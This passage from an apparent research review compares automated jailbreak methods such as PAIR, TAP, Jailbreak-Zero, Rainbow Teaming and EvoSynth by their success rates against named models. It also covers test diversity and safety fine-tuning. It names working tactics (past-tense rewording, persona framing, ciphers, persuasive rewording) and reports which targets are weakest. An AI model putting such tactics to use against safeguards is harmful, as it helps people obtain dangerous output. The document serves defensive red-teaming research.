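| Trained on 2,000 chosen from 5,000 | 52.5% | 346 | 12 |

Removing near-duplicates from the largest pool lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points and nearly doubled the number of topics. A developer who wants varied attacks would probably accept that trade-off. The attacker trained on the deduplicated pool still succeeded far more often than the untrained one, so training can improve both success and variety if the examples are varied enough.

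Training on random successes reduced the number of topics by 7%, much less than the loss of spread in Tava's runs. The two measures aren't equivalent, since Tava compared attacks on the same goal and Hu and colleagues counted topics across a whole category. The training also differed, because Jailbreak-Zero's attacker learned from a fixed set of examples while Tava's attackers kept learning from their own latest successes.

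An attacker model can also produce more varied prompts without training. Hu and colleagues showed the untrained attacker one of its earlier successful prompts and asked for one on a different topic. This raised the number of topics from 196 to 225, but the share of successful prompts fell from 21.1% to 16.3%.

The researchers also tested whether the attacker would keep working as the target improved. In each of two rounds, they trained the target to refuse successful prompts from the untrained attacker, then trained the attacker on new examples collected against the improved target. This attacker had learned from varied examples and from examples that read like real users' prompts.

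| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.1%, 196 topics | 48.4%, 321 topics |
| After one round | 17.5%, 182 topics | 42.1%, 302 topics |
| After two rounds | 13.7%, 165 topics | 39.4%, 306 topics |

The untrained attacker's success rate fell by about a third over the two rounds, and the trained attacker's fell by about a fifth. But the target had been trained on the untrained attacker's prompts, so the test was easier for the trained attacker. A target that learned to refuse the trained attacker's prompts might have resisted it better.

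### Results on newer models

Jailbreak-Zero's near-perfect results don't carry over to all newer targets. It succeeded on 70.5% of HarmBench goals against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64% against a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Against GPT-5, its success rate was only 23% with minimal reasoning and 14% with slightly more reasoning.

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 37 methods and 20 models. Every test used HarmBench goals, the same judge (GPT-4o mini) and the same helper model (DeepSeek V3.2). The table shows the share of goals achieved by methods from each family and by EvoSynth, in which a team of agents evolves new attack methods.

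| Method | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 2.0% | 1.5% | 22.5% | 44.0% |
| GPTFuzzer (genetic) | 11.0% | 0% | 51.0% | 96.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming (quality-diversity) | 0.5% | 12.0% | 73.5% | 18.5% |
| Tree search (attacker model) | 11.0% | 8.0% | 49.5% | 80.5% |
| PAIR (attacker model) | 38.5% | 13.0% | 74.5% | 93.0% |
| EvoSynth (team of agents) | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100% | 100% |

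PAIR beat the other methods from the three families on all but one of these targets, and EvoSynth beat every other method. But each method kept its own settings for iterations and queries, so the ranking could reflect those settings as much as the methods themselves. PAIR also did better than tree search on all four models, the opposite of what Mehrotra and colleagues found with TAP in 2023.

Some results are so uneven that the set-up probably affected them too. Rainbow Teaming achieved 73.5% of goals on Gemini 3 Pro but only 5.5% on Mistral Large 3, where GPTFuzzer achieved 97.5%. Rainbow Teaming was also at a disadvantage because it searches for any unsafe response within a category, while HarmBench tests for particular behaviours.

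Franco's study is the main evidence for models released in 2026. It covers PAIR, TAP, a method that rewords each request once to make it more persuasive, and fixed disguises such as ciphers.

| Method | Most prompts per goal | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 36 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 96 | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| One persuasive rewording | 1 | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
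| Fixed disguises, share of attempts | – | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive prompt worked almost as often as a full tree search, so it was much more efficient per prompt. On Fable 5, the single prompt hardly worked. The best method for a given budget can therefore change between model versions. Some of this difference may be due to the attacker, though, because Franco switched to a newer attacker model before testing Fable 5.1.

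Part of the difference between targets comes from how often they reply. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to 56% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates on the two models were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

### The results side by side

The table below lists the main comparisons. Percentages from different rows can't be ranked, because the rows differ in almost every other respect too.

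| Methods and study | Target (release year) | Budget | Judge | Success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer; PAPILLON; AttnGCG (Martignago and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 500 iterations per goal | Llama Guard 3 | 83%; 22%; 6% of goals | Not measured |
| Genetic algorithm; mutation-only search; AutoDAN with word stage (Sun and Karafili) | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Eight generations; AutoDAN's not stated | Refusal phrases | 24%; 30%; 61% of goals | Not measured |
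| RainbowPlus; Rainbow Teaming (Dang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,000 iterations, but RainbowPlus writes more prompts in each | Language model | 70–76%; 36–47% of stored prompts | Similar scores |
| Jailbreak-Zero; AutoDAN-Turbo; PAIR (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-4o (2024) | Equal tokens | GPT-4o | 98%; 87%; 39% of goals | Not measured |
| Jailbreak-Zero trained on random successes; on varied successes (Hu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 20,000 prompts per category | Llama Guard 3, five of five responses | 56%; 53% of prompts | 182; 346 topics |
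| Trained attacker; same kind of model, prompted only (Padmakumar and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B (2025) | Training not counted | Qwen3 235B | 85%; 34% of attacks on familiar goals | Not given for this attacker |
| PAIR; GPTFuzzer; Rainbow Teaming (*OpenRT*) | GPT-5.2 (2025) | Each method's own settings | GPT-4o mini | 39%; 11%; 0.5% of goals | Embedding distance |
| TAP; PAIR; one persuasive rewording (Franco) | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Up to 36; 96; 1 prompts per goal | Four of five language models | 8.5%; 7.7%; 3.0% of goals | Not measured |

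None of these studies gives a genetic method, a quality-diversity method and an attacker model the same budget. *OpenRT* tests all three families without matching their budgets. Hu and colleagues do match budgets, but only among attacker models. The comparisons of QDRT with other trained attackers and of ToxSearch with and without species control more of the set-up, but each mostly covers one family and uses small open models as targets.

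The table has no results from genetic or quality-diversity methods on targets released in 2026. It also doesn't show whether a trained attacker still beats a prompted one when the prompted one can use the training budget for extra attempts.

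## Do more diverse attacks make better tests and safer models?

Samvelyan and colleagues gave two reasons for building variety into Rainbow Teaming. A narrow set of attacks can miss weaknesses, and a model trained to refuse only those attacks may remain vulnerable to others. Software testers have debated the first claim for more than a decade. The evidence for the second comes from experiments that fine-tune a model on attacks and then attack it again.

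### Spreading tests apart

Adaptive random testing is a simple way to make tests diverse. Suppose a program takes a number from 0 to 100, and a tester has already tried 10 and 90. The method draws a few random candidates, say 15, 50 and 80, and measures how far each is from its nearest earlier test. The distances are 5, 40 and 10, so it runs 50 and discards the other two. The method relies on the assumption that failing inputs lie close together, which would make an input far from every passed test more likely to fail than one near a passed test.

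Chen, Kuo and colleagues cite early studies in *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing* in which adaptive random testing needed fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that such studies used faults that were unrealistically easy to trigger and ignored the time spent calculating distances. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with planted faults. Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, recount the most striking case, a fault in a program that classifies triangles. About one random input in 66,000 triggers the fault. Random testing found it in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, though the number of tests they needed did not differ significantly.

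Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, rejected conclusions drawn from planted faults, so his group studied only mistakes that programmers had really made. But the amount of computation is a problem whether the faults are planted or real. Each candidate must be compared with every earlier test, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tests.

Arcuri and Briand also worked out when the method would pay. Suppose a random test fails with probability θ, and spreading the tests apart halves the number needed, from 1/θ to n = 1/(2θ). This saves n runs of the program. With k candidates per test, it costs about kn(n − 1)/2 distance calculations. If t_e is the time to run a test and t_d the time to calculate a distance, the method pays only when:

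**t_e / t_d > k(n − 1)/2**

With ten candidates per test, the required ratio depends heavily on how rare failures are.

| Chance that a random test fails | Tests needed if spread apart | How many times longer a test must take than a distance calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 66,000 | 33,000 | 165,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 2,495 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 245 |

Arcuri and Briand thought a ratio of 165,000 very unlikely in practice.

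### When every test is a query to a language model

A single test in the triangle example took less than a millionth of a second, while the targets in the EvoTox experiments needed about ten seconds per reply. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 3 trillion. Comparing two embeddings of 768 numbers takes a couple of thousand. Even if that comparison took a millisecond, a ten-second reply would take 10,000 times as long, which is enough to justify the method in the last two rows of the table. A judge also has to read each reply, and a noisy target may need several queries per prompt, so each test takes even longer.

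The 2011 objection is therefore much weaker, but generating candidates now takes far more compute. Random numbers take almost none, whereas a language model has to write each candidate prompt, including the nine out of ten that the method discards. Let c be the compute needed to write a prompt divided by the compute needed to test it. Measured in units of one test, spreading prompts apart takes n(1 + 10c) and random testing takes 2n(1 + c), so the method saves compute only if c is below 1/8. If writing a prompt takes as much compute as testing it, the method uses almost three times as much as random testing.

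A tester can avoid this by choosing from existing prompts. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) chose inputs this way for 46 prompt templates and found more failures within a limited budget than it did without the method. Of the distance measures tried, one based on file compression looked most promising. However, the study tested ordinary applications and did not attack a model's safety training.

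Biagiola and colleagues avoid comparing each candidate with every earlier test by keeping a running count of short character sequences. After the strings "aba", "abb" and "bc", the count is two for "ab" and one each for "ba", "bb" and "bc". Adding "abc" would give the counts an entropy of 1.84, while adding "cab" would give 2.13 because it introduces a new pair, so the method would run "cab". Each candidate needs one calculation regardless of how many tests came before, and for the method to be worthwhile, a test has to take only about ten times as long as that calculation.

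On six web applications, this version covered four times as many unique targets as random testing and 3.5 times as many as ordinary adaptive random testing. Each test took seconds, while the entropy calculations took milliseconds. The ordinary version therefore seems to have only slightly outperformed random testing even though each test was slow, so spreading inputs apart doesn't necessarily help when tests are slow.

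The case is also weaker for adversarial prompting, for two reasons. First, Arcuri and Briand proved that the method's advantage shrinks as failures become more common, and many published targets fail often. Second, the method moves away from every earlier test, including the successful ones. In Tava's runs, attacks similar to earlier successes were more likely to succeed than the rest. This supports the assumption that failures cluster, but it also means that moving away from successes lowers the share of attacks that succeed.

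That loss may be acceptable to a red teamer, who usually wants many different failures, not just the first. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) builds this aim into the search by scoring a failing input on its embedding distance from the nearest failure already found. Response quality is a separate objective, so the two don't have to be traded off in a single score.

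### Does a diverse population find more?

Evidence from genetic searches for ordinary tests is less encouraging. In *Measuring and Maintaining Population Diversity in Search-Based Unit Test Generation*, Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020) added diversity to MOSA, the many-objective algorithm for unit tests. They measured diversity in the tests' fitness, behavior when run, and Java statements. Their methods for increasing it included more varied starting populations and fitness sharing, which lowers a candidate's score when many others are similar to it.

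*An Investigation of Search Behaviour in Search-Based Unit Test Generation* (Albunian, 2020) found that more diversity did not generally improve coverage, though it may have helped once a search had stagnated. It also made tests longer, but promoting diversity adaptively reduced this side effect and sometimes improved coverage. Diversity is of little use while a search is still making progress, because it pulls the search in other directions.

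Other results are mildly positive. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Generating Test Suites for Mobile Applications* (2020) reports that preserving diversity gave better or similar coverage and fault detection, but with longer tests and more running time. *Generating Diverse Test Suites for Gson Through Adaptive Fitness Function Selection*, by Almulla and Gay, found that greater diversity may bring small gains in fault detection. That study used 18 real faults in Gson, a library for the JSON data format, so Meyer's objection to planted faults doesn't apply to it.

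### Fine-tuning on varied attacks

To use attacks for safety training, a developer pairs each prompt with a refusal or another safe reply and trains the model to give that reply. Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2 7B, which produced 1,500 prompts. They trained the model on the prompts from 12 runs and kept those from the other three for testing.

| Measure | Before | After |
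|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts that succeeded, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR's success rate on a list of harmful behaviours | 14% | 0% |
| Archive prompts that succeeded after a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Score on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Score on general knowledge questions (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness, scored by a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

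The fine-tuned model resisted almost all the held-out prompts, but a new search still filled an archive in which 39% of prompts worked. A developer who only reran old attacks would have thought the model much safer than it was.

The training reduced the model's ordinary abilities only slightly. But Samvelyan and colleagues did not train a second model on 1,200 prompts similar to each other, so they can't show that the variety of the prompts mattered.

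Lee and colleagues compared training sets by fine-tuning six copies of Gemma 2B, each on 1,024 prompts from a different attack method, with refusals the model itself had written. They tried every method's attacks on every copy. The copy trained on prompts from their two-stage GFlowNet attacker was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods. None of the other five copies could withstand the GFlowNet attacker's prompts. Scores on six ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

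The sets had the same number of prompts but differed in both variety and success rate. Before fine-tuning, 85% of the two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded, compared with 18% of those from a model shown five examples and 4% from a model trained to imitate known attacks. The last two sets were varied, so variety without success evidently wasn't enough.

The fairest comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning, whose prompts worked even more often but were almost identical. Training on them left the model vulnerable to the varied attacks. This is good evidence against training on nearly identical attacks, but it doesn't show how much more a model benefits from highly varied attacks than from moderately varied ones.

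### Changing only the variety

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to vary one kind of diversity at a time while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. To test wording, they compared 3,000 examples from their dataset with 3,000 rewritten in simpler vocabulary and 3,000 chosen for their similarity to one another. To test jailbreak tactics, they disguised the same requests with either one tactic or a mixture. A language model rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The percentages below are averages over seven test sets, some of which differed between the two experiments.

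| Experiment | Training data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No extra training | 27% |
| Wording | Simplified vocabulary | 19% |
| Wording | Most similar examples | 19% |
| Wording | Original examples | 12% |
| Tactics | No extra training | 37% |
| Tactics | Requests moved into the past tense | 24% |
| Tactics | Rewriting and nesting (ReNeLLM) | 20% |
| Tactics | Mixture of tactics | 10% |

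The varied data did best in both experiments, but other differences may have contributed. The mixture included only disguised requests that had already got past Llama 3.1 8B's defences, and Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the single tactics. The mixture's examples may have been more useful because they worked. On a test set of past-tense requests, the model trained only on the past tense gave harmful replies to 12%, while the model trained on the mixture did so for 3%. This gives some support to that explanation, because if variety helped only by covering more tactics, the model trained only on the past tense should have done at least as well on this test.

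Wu and colleagues also compared training on two categories of harm with training on all 14. The narrow training did slightly better on its own two categories and worse on the rest, though it still made the model safer overall.

The main contrary evidence comes from Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They trained two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models to prefer a safe reply over an unsafe one that the same model had given. They varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to 12, separately from the amount of data. They then tested the models on topics and styles absent from training. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly. The amount of data mattered more, and for three of the four models most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples.

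This is a harder test than Wu and colleagues' because no training set could include the tested attacks. The training examples are also more similar in effectiveness, since each had drawn an unsafe reply from the model being trained. Still, the amount of data isn't fully separate from its variety. A thousand different requests about cybercrime count as one topic but differ in many other ways, so adding examples also adds variety that counting topics doesn't measure.

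Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) varied the responses and kept the prompts fixed. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, they generated many short partial responses to one harmful request, dropped those that resembled others and completed only the most promising. After safety training on the unsafe responses found this way, 24% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 36% for responses from ordinary repeated sampling and 41% for responses from an older method of generating varied text. Their method also finds more unsafe responses from a limited number of samples, so variety may not have been the only difference between the training sets.

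### Safer, or just less willing?

A model that refused everything would resist every attack in these experiments. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked for excessive refusal using harmless requests that look harmful. Llama 3.1 70B began refusing more than 20% of them after almost 4,000 training examples. In a larger experiment with 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the standard requests and 70% of a harder set, while Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate stayed stable. General knowledge tests can miss the problem. Llama 3.1 70B kept its multiple-choice scores even though its written answers changed a great deal.

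Researchers disagree about the obvious remedy, which is to add harmless requests to the training data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that every mixture with general harmless data left models less resistant to attack, and they advise against it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) pairs each real attack with a harmless prompt framed like an attack. Such pairs may work better because they teach the model to respond to the request itself rather than its framing.

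### Separate faults or different wording?

Diverse attacks are most useful to a tester when they reveal weaknesses that need separate fixes. Without its similarity check, Rainbow Teaming filled its archive with nearly identical prompts. The archive covered every risk category, but it may have exposed only one weakness that had little to do with category. It helps a tester to know that a weakness is so general, but finding it repeatedly adds little.

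Fine-tuning can roughly test whether two kinds of attack exploit the same weakness in a model, because if they do, training on one should also stop the other. Wu and colleagues' results allow this comparison for two test sets, one of requests in the past tense and one of requests written for an invented persona.

| Training data | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Persona attacks that succeeded |
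|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41% | 44% |
| Past tense only | 12% | 49% |
| ReNeLLM only | 20% | 36% |
| Mixture of tactics | 3% | 9% |

Training on past-tense attacks stopped most past-tense attacks but no persona attacks, so these two tactics probably exploit different weaknesses. Training on ReNeLLM attacks, which rely on a different tactic, halved the success of past-tense attacks. This suggests that ReNeLLM and past-tense attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses. The underlying requests also differed between the test sets, so tactics may not fully explain these results.

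If fine-tuning a model against one attack fails to protect it against another, that result is more informative than a success would be. Fine-tuning can make a model warier of all unusual prompts, which would stop many unrelated attacks. To conclude that two attacks exploit the same weakness, a tester would also need to show that the retrained model still answers harmless prompts written in the same styles.
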